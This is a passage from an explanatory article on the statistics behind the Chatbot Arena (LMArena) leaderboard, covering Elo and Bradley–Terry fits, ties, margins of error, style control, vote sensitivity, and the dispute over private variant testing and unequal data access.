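where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the expected result is the predicted chance of winning, and K sets the size of the change. This suits chess because players improve and decline, and because a chess federation can update two players' ratings without recalculating everyone else's.

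The drawback is that the final ratings depend on the order of the battles. Suppose A and B start with equal ratings, K is 4, and A wins 60 of 100 battles. A finishes about 17 points behind B if all its wins come first, and about 110 points ahead if they all come last. The Bradley–Terry fit gives A a 70-point lead in both cases. Real votes arrive in a more mixed order, but the latest ones still count for more.

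Chiang and colleagues reported in December 2023 that they had tried to find a value of K that kept the ratings stable while letting new models rise quickly. They settled on shuffling the votes 1,000 times and combining the results. This gave consistent ratings, but the margins of error were too wide because they reflected the instability of the sequential method. The team then switched to Bradley–Terry, since Arena has the full history of votes and most language models do not change after release, so ratings don't need to be updated one battle at a time. The average ratings hardly moved, but models with few votes now had visibly wider margins than models with many.

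Elo and Bradley–Terry are closely related, since each Elo update is a small step towards lowering the loss that Bradley–Terry minimises. In *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil point out that sequentially updated scores never converge, which is useful if the competitors change over time but a drawback if they don't. They used sequential updates for RedTeam Arena, which ranks models, players and target phrases together.

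The assumption that models stay the same can still fail, because developers can change a model behind an API without telling anyone. Chiang and colleagues had been pooling votes for two versions of GPT-4. When they separated them, the March 2023 version scored 1201 and the June version 1152, a 49-point gap that means the older version would win about 57% of battles between them. The newer version may have been worse, but most of their votes came from different periods, so the voters or their prompts might have changed instead. The older version also had not faced the models released after its retirement. The team put it back on the site, and it still did well after 1,000 new votes, which made a change in the voters a less likely explanation.

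### What to do with ties

The basic formula does not allow for ties. Arena initially counted each tie as half a win and half a loss. The code that Huang and colleagues describe counts a decided vote as two identical results and a tie as one win and one loss, which is equivalent.

How ties are counted affects how far apart the scores are. If A wins 48 battles, B wins 32 and 20 are ties, counting each tie as half a win gives A 58% and a lead of 56 points. Leaving ties out gives A 60% of the decided battles and a lead of 70 points. The order of the models is the same, but when ties count as half, a model's "chance of winning" includes half of the battles that voters would call even.

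Two older statistical models give ties a probability of their own. If π is the exponential of a model's strength, the Rao–Kupper model sets

P(A wins) = π_A / (π_A + νπ_B),

and P(B wins) in the same way with A and B exchanged. What remains is the chance of a tie. The idea is that voters can't tell two answers apart when the difference between them is below a threshold, and ν is the exponential of that threshold. The Davidson model sets

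P(tie) = ν√(π_A π_B) / (π_A + π_B + ν√(π_A π_B)),

where a larger ν again means more ties.

The Rao–Kupper and Davidson models both predict fewer ties as the rating gap between two language models grows, but the drop is faster under Rao–Kupper. If we choose ν in each so that equally rated language models tie 20% of the time, then at a gap of 400 points Rao–Kupper predicts ties in 7% of battles and Davidson in 13%.

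Ameli and colleagues fitted both to 1.37 million Arena votes on 129 models, of which 20.4% were ties. With one value of ν for all pairs, the errors on ties exceeded 10%. Evidently, some equally matched pairs tie more often than others. For example, two versions of the same model may tie more often than two unrelated models of equal strength because their answers are nearly identical. The team therefore gave each pair its own threshold, calculated from parameters for its two models. This cut the errors in fitting ties by a factor of about 100 and improved the fit to wins and losses by a similar amount.

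The improvement is a little less impressive than it sounds, because the version used for the team's main ranking has 20 tie parameters per model, or 2,580 in total, for 3,455 pairs of models. But the team also reports better predictions, so the improvement is not just overfitting.

The choice hardly affects the top of the leaderboard, where language models kept stable ranks across the 12 statistical models that Ameli and colleagues compared. Ranks lower down varied more. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) reports that removing ties had similarly little effect on rankings. The order stayed the same on Chatbot Arena data and two other public datasets. On a private dataset with 45 language models, only two pairs swapped places, and the intervals widened on average from 0.185 to 0.195 because fewer votes remained.

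### Correcting for unequal sampling

Some pairs of models are compared far more often than others. This would affect only the precision of the scores if one number per model described voters' preferences perfectly. Otherwise, the pairs compared most often have the most influence on the scores themselves.

In the earlier example, A and C split 100 votes evenly, and the fit put A 47 points above C. If they had split 900 votes evenly, with the other results unchanged, the gap would have been 7 points, and A's predicted chance of beating B would have been 50.5% instead of 53%. The scores would have changed because the platform showed A and C together more often, even though voters' preferences were the same.

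In July 2025, Arena introduced an improved correction that weights each battle in inverse proportion to how often its two models are paired. In the example, each of the 900 votes between A and C would count a ninth as much as a vote on another pair, and the gap would return to 47 points. The scores then depend less on which models the platform chooses to show.

The correction makes the scores less precise because it gives more weight to the few votes on rare pairs. If each vote were weighted in exact inverse proportion to how often its pair appears, one vote on the rarest pair among the twelve models in the 2024 data would count as much as about 100 votes on the most common pair. Arena reported wider margins of error and more ties in the rankings after the change, especially in arenas with few votes per model.

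Battles against retired models also stay in the fit. If two current models have both faced the same retired model, those results still help to compare them. Since August 2025, Arena's published vote counts have included these battles.

### Margins of error

Until July 2025, Arena calculated margins of error by bootstrapping. A program draws votes at random from the real ones, with repeats allowed, until it has a new set of the same size. It fits the scores to the new set, repeats this many times and reports the range that contains 95% of the results. This works but takes a lot of computation.

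Arena replaced it with a formula. In outline, the uncertainty of the fitted strengths is

H⁻¹ V H⁻¹,

where H measures how quickly the total loss rises as the strengths move away from their best values, and V measures how much individual votes disagree about which way to move them. Arena found that the results closely matched those from bootstrapping. The formula is also part of LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the open-source package behind the leaderboards, which runs more than 30 times faster than the older code.

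A simple approximation is enough to plan how many votes a comparison needs. When a model wins about half of its n battles, the standard error of its win rate is 0.5/√n. Near an even split, one percentage point of win rate is worth about 7 points of score, so the standard error of the score is about

347/√n points.

A 95% margin of 5 points requires about 18,500 votes, and a margin of 2 points requires about 116,000. The table compares this approximation with margins published in September 2026.

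| Model | Votes | Approximate margin | Published margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2,906 | 12.6 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 18,090 | 5.1 | 5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 27,189 | 4.1 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (high effort) | 72,099 | 2.5 | 4 |

The published margin for the newest model is smaller than the approximation, probably because ties vary less than wins and losses. The margins for the models with the most votes are larger than the approximation, because it treats the opponents' strengths as known when they are also uncertain, and because the weighting reduces the value of extra votes on common pairs. Opus 4.6 has four times as many votes as Kimi K3, so the approximation would give it half the margin, but its published margin is only a fifth smaller.

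Both methods treat the votes as independent. Huang and colleagues note that the same people may vote on several prompts, so the true uncertainty may be larger than the published margins.

### From scores to ranks

Arena used to publish only the best rank that a model's margin of error allowed. This rank was one plus the number of models whose lowest plausible score was above the model's highest plausible score. LMArena later acknowledged that this method favored models with few votes, because their wider margins raised their highest plausible scores.

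The September 2026 scores show the problem. The best possible ranks in this table come from the rounded scores and margins, so they may be off by a place.

| Model | Place by score | Score | Votes | Plausible range | Best possible rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 1507 | 27,189 | 1502–1512 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 1494 | 61,238 | 1490–1498 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 8 | 1494 | 5,125 | 1485–1503 | 1 |
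| Kimi K3 | 12 | 1489 | 18,090 | 1484–1494 | 5 |

Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash have the same score, but the old method would have ranked Gemini tied for first and Opus third, only because Gemini had fewer votes.

LMArena now sorts models by score and gives each one a unique rank. Next to that rank, it shows a rank spread, from the model's best possible rank to its worst. The worst rank is one plus the number of other models whose highest plausible score is above this model's lowest.

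LMArena treats two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap, but this can hide a clear difference. At least five other models could plausibly rank above Fable 5, so its spread runs from 1 to at least 6. Kimi K3's spread starts at 5, so the two overlap, even though Fable 5's lowest plausible score is 8 points above Kimi K3's highest. Scores and their margins of error are a better guide for a buyer comparing two particular models.

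Two models can differ by a statistically clear amount even if their score ranges overlap. If each score has a margin of error of 5 points and the errors are independent, the margin for the difference is about 7 points (5 × √2). A gap of 8 points would then be statistically clear, although the two ranges would still overlap.

### Style control

A fitted score reflects everything that affects the vote, including the length and layout of the answers. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the team behind Arena tried to separate these effects by adding them to the regression:

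P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄).

The four z terms measure how the two answers differ in length and in their numbers of Markdown lists, headers and bold passages. For each term, the team divided the difference between the two answers' counts by the sum of those counts, so 20 extra tokens matter more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. The team then normalised the results to make the four coefficients comparable.

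| Terms in the fit | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length has by far the largest effect. Increasing the normalised length difference by one standard deviation raises an evenly matched model's chance of winning from 50% to about 56%, equivalent to 43 points. The same increase in lists adds only about 5 points. Without a term for length, the coefficient for lists more than triples, because answers with more lists tend to be longer and the list term absorbs part of the effect of length.

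The adjustment changed some ranks considerably.

| Model | Original rank | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to tie ChatGPT-4o for first place, and GPT-4o mini fell from fourth to eleventh. These ranks all used the old method, and many models had similar scores, so a move of several places may reflect a small change in score.

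The regression estimates the effect of length largely from how votes between the same models change as the difference in length changes. This doesn't prove that length caused the votes. A model may write more on a reasoning problem because it sets out its steps, which may also make the answer more accurate. LMSYS acknowledges this and calls the analysis observational. The adjustment can therefore take away deserved credit, as AlpacaEval's length correction can. A randomised trial in which the platform varied the length of answers but not their content would provide stronger evidence.

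The terms also assume that a given difference in style has the same effect for every model and prompt, which is doubtful. In August 2025, Arena made the ordinary fit the default again for its Search leaderboard, because style affected votes on search answers differently from votes in ordinary chat.

Style control can't remove the effect of features that nobody has measured. After newer models became more emotionally expressive, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added controls for the number of emoji and five levels of sentiment, from very negative to very positive. These could reduce the advantage a model gets from a cheerful tone, but humor or flattery could still help if none of the controls captured it.

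An adjusted score predicts which model would win if the two answers had the same length and formatting. It is more useful than the unadjusted score to a developer who can control length with a prompt, but less useful to one who will show users the answers unchanged.

The same kind of adjustment can bring an LLM judge closer to human voters. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), correcting the judge's choices for length raised the rank correlation with Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. Arena had not yet introduced style control, so its scores still reflected voters' preference for longer answers. The improvement suggests that the judge favored long answers more than the voters did.

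### Battles inside ordinary chats

In March 2026, Arena began turning 10% of its direct chats, in which a user talks to one model, into battles between two randomly chosen models. Votes from these battles have counted towards the leaderboards since 12 May. The battles increase the number of votes per day, and their prompts tend to be longer and harder, with more coding. But Arena found that voters were biased towards the model on the left and towards models from the same developer as the one that had written the earlier turns of the conversation.

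Arena added a term for each bias to the fits for text, vision, search and documents. In outline, the formula becomes

P(left wins) = σ(β_left − β_right + γ_position D + γ_developer S).

D is 1 for a battle inside a direct chat and 0 otherwise. S can be 1 if only the left model shares a developer with the model that wrote the earlier turns, −1 if only the right model does, and 0 otherwise.

The preference for the left side is easier to handle, because every model gets the bonus about equally often if the platform assigns sides at random. Without a correction, the preference would make the scores slightly too close together, but it would not favor any particular developer.

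The developer bias doesn't cancel out in this way. If a company's models are popular in direct chats, they will have written more of the earlier turns, so the company's models will receive the bonus more often. Without the extra term, that popularity would raise the company's scores in the rankings.

The term removes the average advantage without identifying its cause. A second answer may seem better because it continues in a familiar style, which is a reason to remove the effect. But people who chose a developer's model for a conversation may also genuinely prefer that developer's answers, and the term removes that preference too. The term also has a single coefficient, so it treats the advantage as the same for all developers. If one developer's models benefit twice as much as the average, part of their advantage remains in their scores.

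Neither term corrects for the change in prompts. A model that is unusually good at long coding tasks will gain from the new battles because it really does perform better on the new mix of work. Arena therefore warned that scores might shift slightly as it added the votes collected since March.

The new votes also contain no ties, because Arena discards a battle when the user skips the vote. If people skip pairs they consider equally good, the remaining votes will show larger gaps than ordinary battles between the same models. Leaving out the 20 ties in the earlier example raised A's lead from 56 points to 70. The terms for position and developer don't correct this, so a larger share of direct-chat votes could spread the scores out even if no model improved.

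### How few votes can change the leader

A margin of error describes how much a score would vary with a different random sample of votes. Huang and colleagues asked whether the top rank could depend on a very small number of particular votes. Testing every possible set of votes would take far too long, so they used a formula to estimate how much the gap between two models would change without each vote. They then removed the votes that did most to keep the leader ahead, fitted the scores again and checked whether the order had changed. This takes less than three minutes on a laptop for about 50,000 votes.

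Removing two of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes was enough to make two preview versions of GPT-4 swap first and second place. In both votes, one of the GPT-4 versions had lost to a much lower-ranked model. One prompt was about making Python classes that people could install with a standard tool, and the other was about challenging C++ projects for a student's CV. GPT-5.1, used as a judge, rated GPT-4's answer clearly better both times.

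Upsets like these change scores the most because the size of each change depends on the difference between the actual and predicted results. When a model with a predicted 95% chance of winning loses, its score moves almost twice as much as it would after a loss in an even match.

The result is less alarming because the leaders must have been nearly tied. The data covers 64 models, with an average of about 1,800 votes each. Removing one surprising loss from a record of that size raises a model's score by roughly 0.4 points. For two removals to change the order, the leaders must have been within about a point of each other, so the chance of one beating the other was close to 50.1%. Their margins of error would have been many times larger than the gap.

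The team repeated the test on other data, and also on ranks that take the margins of error into account.

| Data | Votes | Removed to change the leader | Removed to change the group tied for first | Same leader after removing a random 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 29 | 77% of trials |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 125 | 100% |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 160 | 100% |
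| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 25 | 100% |
| MT-bench, human votes | 3,355 | 92 | 92 | 100% |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | – | 100% |

Margins of error help but don't solve the problem. On Chatbot Arena, 29 votes, or 0.05% of the total, still changed the group tied for first. On Search Arena, changing the tied group took fewer votes than changing the leader, because the group changes if even one more model joins the tie.

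The basketball result suggests that the sensitivity comes mainly from close competition rather than anything peculiar to chatbots. Another test supports this. When the team removed all battles involving the second-placed GPT-4 version, changing the leader took 38 votes instead of two. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench was more robust because it used expert voters and carefully chosen questions. But it also compared only six models, and a larger gap between the top two could also explain its robustness.

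*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) extended the method to adding and reversing votes. On nearly the same Chatbot Arena data, reversing three votes or adding nine was enough to change the leader. Changing the leader by removing votes took five removals with their method and two with Huang and colleagues' method. Neither method checks every combination, so even fewer votes might be enough in each case.

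They also tried a stricter test, in which a lower-ranked model had to overtake the one above it by more than the models' margins of error. This took 13 times as many changes on average, but in several datasets changing less than 5% of the votes was still enough. Removing all the battles of one influential model could also reorder many of the others, which is a reason for Arena to keep votes on retired models in the fit.

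Arena does not seem to have published a reply to these studies. Tamara Broderick, senior author of the first study, told MIT News that the influential voters may have clicked the wrong button, not paid attention or been unsure. Her team suggests asking voters how confident they are. The regression could then give confident votes more weight, although careless voters can be confident too.

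## Private testing, unequal data and manipulation of leaderboards

A ranking can mislead even if every vote is honest and the statistical model fits the votes well. Developers can test many versions of a model and publish only the best one, and some developers see far more of the voters' prompts than others do. In April 2025, a model from Meta drew attention to these problems.

### Llama 4

Meta's Llama 4 Maverick entered Arena's leaderboard in second place. Voters had tried a version called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", which Meta had tuned for human preference and which differed from the version people could download.

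Willison (2025) reprints Arena's statement of 8 April. Arena released the results of more than 2,000 battles for public inspection and said it was adding the downloadable version. It also wrote that Meta should have made the customisation clearer, and it promised to update its own policy. Arena now requires written confirmation that the two versions match before it publishes an early score.

The second-place ranking came from real votes by people who liked the experimental model's answers, but anyone who downloaded Llama 4 because of that score got a different model. Collecting more votes would only have measured the unavailable model more precisely.

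### Counting the private variants

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, an audit of Arena that subsequently appeared at the NeurIPS conference. It uses data on 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 developers. Several of the authors work at Cohere, which sells language models, and learned about private testing through the company's submissions to Arena. Their employment also gives them an interest in how Arena treats smaller developers.

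Arena removes battles with unreleased models from the data it publishes, so the team had to collect its own. From January to March 2025, a program started 5,864 battles on the website, about 150 a day, and asked each model who had trained it. Arena discards conversations like these, so they should not have affected the scores. As a further precaution, the program voted only for ties.

On the main leaderboard, the team found 27 unreleased models from Meta, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon, but only one from the start-up Reka and none from academic laboratories. Another 16 Meta models in the vision arena brought the company's total to 43. These counts rely on models naming their developer correctly and are probably too low. The crawl found six private Cohere models, four of them on the main leaderboard, while Arena counted nine over a slightly longer period.

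Arena gave that figure in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, where it rejected the charge of favoritism. It said any developer could submit as many variants as Arena had capacity for, and large laboratories submitted more because they develop more models. It also pointed out that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. But it promised to state explicitly that developers may test several variants, so the old policy had evidently not made this clear, and a small developer could easily have been unaware that it had this right.

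### How much the best of many gains by luck

Every score contains some random error. If a developer tests many variants and publishes only the highest-scoring one, that variant probably had better luck than the others.

We can work out how much this is worth from the approximate standard error of 347/√n points, which is 6.3 points for 3,000 votes. If N variants are identical, the highest of their scores will on average exceed their true strength by

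c × 347/√n,

where c is the average maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. For 50 variants c is 2.25, so the gain is about 14 points. That would raise the chance of winning an even battle from 50% to 52%.

LMArena estimated the gain at about 11 points for the same number of variants and votes. Singh and colleagues got 17.7 points because they replaced c with √(2 log N), which overestimates c unless N is very large. The two sides' estimates for identical variants are therefore fairly close.

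Fresh votes also remove this kind of luck. If the developer publishes the winning variant and Arena pools the old votes with m new ones, the remaining gain is roughly

14 × 3,000/(3,000 + m) points.

It falls to 7 points after 3,000 new votes and to 1.4 points after 27,000. It would be zero from the start if Arena counted only the new votes.

Singh and colleagues also tried the experiment on Arena. In March 2025, they submitted the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the margins of error overlap, so the gap could be due to chance. This is correct, since the gap is 17 points and the margin for the difference is about 30. But the team already knew that the models were identical, and the experiment shows that a developer could have gained four places by publishing only the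 higher-scoring copy.

The margins of about 21 points correspond to only about 1,000 votes per copy. With so few votes, such a gain was more likely, and a difference of four places means very little.

### When the variants really differ

Developers usually test variants that differ in training data, settings or style rather than 50 copies of the same model, and some variants are better than others. Singh and colleagues therefore also simulated variants of unequal strength, and the size of the resulting gain became the paper's most disputed number.

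One version of the paper reports a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants in its summary of findings, but about 50 points from testing 20 in its main text and appendix. These figures cannot both be right for the same simulation, because testing more variants can only raise the expected maximum. The conference abstract and slides give no figure.

Arena objected that the result depends entirely on how much the simulated variants differ, and that the team had chosen this spread arbitrarily. *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena's technical note on the simulation, reports negligible score differences among 50 identical variants. The objection about the spread is sound, but a test with identical variants cannot show how much a developer gains from variants that differ.

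The table compares the two cases at 3,000 votes per variant. In the second case, the variants' true strengths have a standard deviation of 20 points, a value chosen for illustration.

| Variants tested | Identical variants: gain, all luck | Different variants: total gain | Part due to luck | Part that is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 12 | 1 | 11 |
| 10 | 10 | 32 | 3 | 29 |
| 27 | 13 | 42 | 4 | 38 |
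| 50 | 14 | 47 | 4 | 43 |

When variants differ this much, over 90% of the gain reflects voters' real preference for the chosen variant over the average one. Singh and colleagues call this gain a bias and note that it persists however many votes come in. But the published model's score would be accurate. The developer has an advantage because it could use Arena's voters to choose which model to publish.

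There is little evidence on how much real variants differ. The team submitted two versions of Aya-Vision-32B, both of which had done well in Cohere's internal tests. They scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models between them. The 38-point gap slightly exceeds its margin of error of about 34 points. One pair is not enough to estimate the spread, but a spread of 20 points is at least plausible.

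Unequal access to private testing can therefore change a ranking without making any score wrong. Suppose company A's variants average 1200 points with a spread of 20, and company B submits a single model with a true strength of 1220. If A tests ten variants and publishes the best, the published model has an expected score of 1232 and a true strength of about 1229. Voters prefer it to B's model, although A's variants are worse than B's model on average. B might also have found a better variant if it had tested ten.

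LMArena defended private testing by arguing that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. In a response quoted by The Decoder, the team wrote that if such testing helps models suit the preferences of millions of people, "that's a positive thing".

Picking one model out of 27 by its votes is best-of-N sampling applied to whole models, with the voters as the scorer. Whether this selection is beneficial depends on why voters prefer the chosen variant. It will tend to choose a more accurate model if the variants differ mainly in how often they are right, but it will choose the longest or most cheerful one if they differ mainly in length or cheerfulness. Meta released a different version of Llama 4 from the one voters liked, which suggests that it did not think the voters' choice was the best for general use.

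A direct test would compare the chosen variant with the rejected ones on tasks with checkable answers. Outsiders can't do this for Llama 4 because Meta has not published the variants.

### Who gets the prompts

Every battle sends the user's prompt to two models, usually through their developers' own servers, so developers whose models appear more often collect more prompts. Developers don't receive votes this way, but under the policy at the time, they could ask Arena for 20% of the data on their own models.

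Singh and colleagues estimated each developer's share of the data from the published vote counts.

| Developers or models | Estimated share of Arena's data |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20.4% |
| Google | 19.2% |
| OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together | 62.8% |
| 83 open-weight models together | 29.7% |
| Allen AI, Stanford, Princeton and UC Berkeley together | About 0.9% |

The rows overlap, since Meta's Llama models are open-weight. In its reply, Arena complained that the paper put the share of open models at only 8.8%, when Arena's own statistics gave 40.9%. The 8.8% figure left out models such as Llama and Gemma, which have public weights but restrictive licences. The conference slides put proprietary models at 61.4% of the data, which leaves 38.6% for all open models, so the two sides now nearly agree on the open share.

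Part of the imbalance comes from how often Arena shows each model. In the team's sample, the highest share of a day's battles for a single model was 34% for both Google and OpenAI, and 3.3% for Reka. The gap is real, but these figures probably exaggerate it. OpenAI's 34% is for GPT-4.5 on the day after its release, when Arena was deliberately showing it more often, and it comes from only 100 battles, so its margin of error is about 9 points. Using each developer's highest daily figure also favors days when the sample happened to include many of that developer's battles, just as reporting the best of many private variants favors lucky scores.

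Arena replied that it favors the best models whichever company made them. This policy is reasonable for a website that depends on volunteers, but it also gives the leading developers the most data for improving their next models.

### Does training on Arena's data help?

To measure how much training on Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter base model from Cohere. Arena battles supplied 0%, 30% and 70% of the three copies' respective training examples, and the rest came from a general mix of instructions, multilingual tasks, mathematics and code. GPT-4o compared each copy's answers to the 500 Arena-Hard prompts with those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The team also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

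| Training examples from Arena | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The increase in win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% is the 112% relative gain in the paper's abstract. If human votes had produced these win rates, the gain would equal about 200 points of Arena score.

But an LLM judge gave the verdicts, and LMArena objected that a fixed set of 500 prompts without human votes does not represent its leaderboard. In an early version of its abstract, *The Leaderboard Illusion* claimed the gain for "the arena distribution", meaning prompts like those on Arena. The NeurIPS abstract more accurately gives Arena-Hard as the test.

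The experiment also lacks an important comparison with a fourth copy trained on ordinary conversations from another chatbot. The first copy may have done badly because it had seen few real users' requests, in which case data from any chat service might have helped as much. The flat MMLU scores don't rule this out, because training on conversations can make a model more useful to ordinary users without teaching it more facts.

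If other good chat data would be as useful as Arena's, the unequal distribution of Arena's data matters most to small developers. OpenAI and Google already collect many conversations from their own chatbots, so Arena's data adds relatively little to what they have. A university laboratory without a chatbot would gain much more from the same prompts.

Some Arena prompts recur from month to month, so a developer with one month's prompts could prepare for part of the next month's test, an advantage that only Arena's own data can give. Among 197,217 conversations that Arena sent to Cohere's models, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025, or 9% counting near-copies. The duplicate filter that Arena strengthened in July 2025 reduces this advantage for the most common prompts but not for those that only a few people repeat.

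### What happens when models retire

Arena can't keep every old model in battles, because each one leaves fewer votes for the others. In early 2025, its public code listed 47 models as retired. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models averaged ten or fewer battles between 3 March and 23 April, and described those 205 as silently retired.

That description is slightly overstated. The 205 and the 47 add up to more than 243, so the two groups almost certainly overlap. Arena had probably retired about 160 models without notice. The difference between types of model was also modest, with 80% of proprietary models and just under 90% of open ones retired or inactive.

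Retiring a model from a leaderboard can distort the scores if the prompts change afterwards. In a simulation of 2,000 battles among four models, the prompts shifted from one kind of task to another. One model was poor at the first task but good at the second. When it was retired halfway through, it kept the low score it had earned on the first task, and the order of the other models changed as well.

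Arena's prompts have changed, with the share in English falling from more than 80% in April 2023 to little more than half by January 2025. But the simulated reversal was extreme, with the retired model's chance of beating one rival rising from 10% to 80%. The simulation therefore shows that retiring models can disturb a ranking, but not how much it has disturbed Arena's.

A second danger is that too few battles connect the models. If A and B have only met each other, and C and D have only met each other, the votes determine the rating gap within each pair but not between the pairs. The Bradley–Terry fit needs a chain of battles linking all the models, with wins in both directions. Keeping the votes on retired models reduces this danger.

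### Five demands and the policy of 2026

The paper ends with five demands. Cohere explains them in plainer terms in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a summary on its website. The table compares the demands with Arena's policy of 30 April 2026.

| Demand in 2025 | Arena's policy a year later |
|---|---|
| Publish the scores of all variants, with no withdrawals | Not adopted. Developers see the results privately and may withdraw a variant. |
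| Cap private variants, for example at three per developer | Not adopted. Developers may test several, as far as Arena's capacity allows. |
| Retire the weakest 30% within each licence group | Not adopted. Arena may retire a model that is unavailable, has a successor, or has cheaper and better rivals. |
| Choose the pairs whose results are most uncertain | Not adopted. Sampling is typically uniform, with extra battles for new and leading models. |
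| Disclose private tests, retirements and sampling rates | Partly adopted. A public list records the retired models. |

Arena's main concession was the "preliminary" label. In its 2025 reply, the company planned to apply it only when a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, and to remove it after 2,000 fresh votes. The 2026 policy has a stricter rule for applying the label, which now goes on every released model that developers had tested anonymously. But the policy requires only "enough" fresh votes to remove it, so nobody outside Arena can check when it should be removed.

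Fresh votes remove the gain from luck but not the larger gain from choosing among variants that really differ, so the lack of a cap still matters. With the minimum of 1,000 votes, instead of the 3,000 in the earlier calculation, luck would raise the score of the best of ten identical variants by about 17 points rather than 10.

Some of the demands would help more than others. The simulation by Chiang and colleagues showed that choosing the most uncertain pairs would do little to make the scores more precise. The stronger reason to change the sampling is to share the prompts more evenly.

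Publishing every private score might discourage developers from testing early versions at all. A less drastic rule would require developers to publish only the number of variants they tested before each release. Readers could then estimate how much a developer might have gained by luck from choosing among them.

### Dishonest and careless votes

Some voters may try to help a favourite model or harm a rival. Careless voting is a milder problem. If 10% of voters click at random, a model that would otherwise win 60% of its battles against a rival will win 59%, and its lead will shrink from 70 points to 63. Random votes narrow the gaps between scores but rarely put a worse model ahead.

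Dishonest votes all shift a model's rating in the same direction. If a model would win half its battles on honest votes, but 10% of its votes come from people who always favor it, it will win 55% and its rating will rise by 35 points. That is almost twice the gap between first and twelfth place in September 2026.

Dishonest voting could inflate rankings on Arena, according to *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024) and Min and colleagues (2025). Models with few votes are the most exposed, which is another reason to treat a new model's score with caution. By the approximation used for margins of error, a model with 1,000 votes would need about 15 extra wins to gain 5 points, compared with about 400 for a model with 27,000 votes.

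To protect its rankings from manipulation, Arena automatically screens out bots and limits the number of votes from one IP address. It also hides model names, pairs models at random, and filters for leaked identities and anomalous voters.

Each defence has a drawback. A limit per address can block honest users who share a network. Hiding the names does little to stop someone who knows how a model tends to write, as developers do with their own models. Singh and colleagues add that Arena tells developers when a private test begins and what code name it uses, which could make manipulation easier.

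Arena does not publish what share of votes its filter for anomalous voters removes, so outsiders can't tell whether dishonest voting is rare or the filter is catching a lot of it.

### Who pays for the leaderboard

Arena earns money from the companies it ranks. Constantin reports that Arena's paid evaluation service had annualised revenue of $100 million in June 2026, more than three times the December level. Customers pay for what they use, with no fixed yearly commitment, so Arena depends on them coming back.

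This gives Arena a conflict of interest, because its largest customers are also the developers with the most to lose from a cap on private variants or a public record of failed ones. If laboratories pay for some of their private tests, a cap would also directly reduce Arena's income. But Arena also has a reason to resist pressure from these customers, because a high rank is worth little to a laboratory once buyers believe that laboratories can pay for ranks.

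There is no published evidence that a payment has changed a score. The critics also have commercial interests, because Cohere competes with the companies it accuses Arena of favoring. Readers can check the arithmetic of selection and the counts of private models without trusting either side.

Arena argues that it is neutral because it applies the same testing policy to every developer and operates openly. It has published its ranking code and part of its data, and in its 2026 policy it promises that anyone can use them to audit the leaderboard. With these, outsiders can check whether Arena calculated the scores correctly from the published votes.

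The most important disputes, however, concern decisions that Arena makes before it fits the ranking model. Its data releases have left out battles with unreleased models, so an auditor can't use them to count a developer's private variants or see which scores the developer chose not to publish. The April 2026 policy also has no rule separating the paid service from the public leaderboard. An independent auditor with access to the complete records could check whether paying customers receive more private tests or more battles than other developers.

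## What a preference vote can and cannot show

A vote on Arena records only that one person, after reading two answers, liked one of them better. The voter may have missed an error, or may want something that other people don't. These limits would remain even if Arena counted every vote correctly and gave every developer equal access.

### How often voters agree with experts

In 2024, Chiang and colleagues compared voters with experts on 160 battles between GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-2-13B and 160 between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The experts, graduate students at Berkeley, judged the same answers without knowing which model wrote them, and used a search engine to check facts. Voters agreed with the experts in 73% to 83% of battles, and the experts agreed with each other in 79% to 90%. GPT-4, used as a judge, agreed with the experts about as often as the voters did.

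The agreement rates look less impressive once we allow for chance. GPT-4 Turbo won most of the battles, so two people who both usually pick it will often agree even if they never notice the same things. If one picks it in a share p of battles and the other in a share q, and their choices are otherwise unrelated, they will agree in a share

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

The table applies this formula to the published win rates, assuming that every verdict names a winner.

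| Who is compared | Llama battles: actual | Llama battles: by chance | GPT-3.5 battles: actual | GPT-3.5 battles: by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
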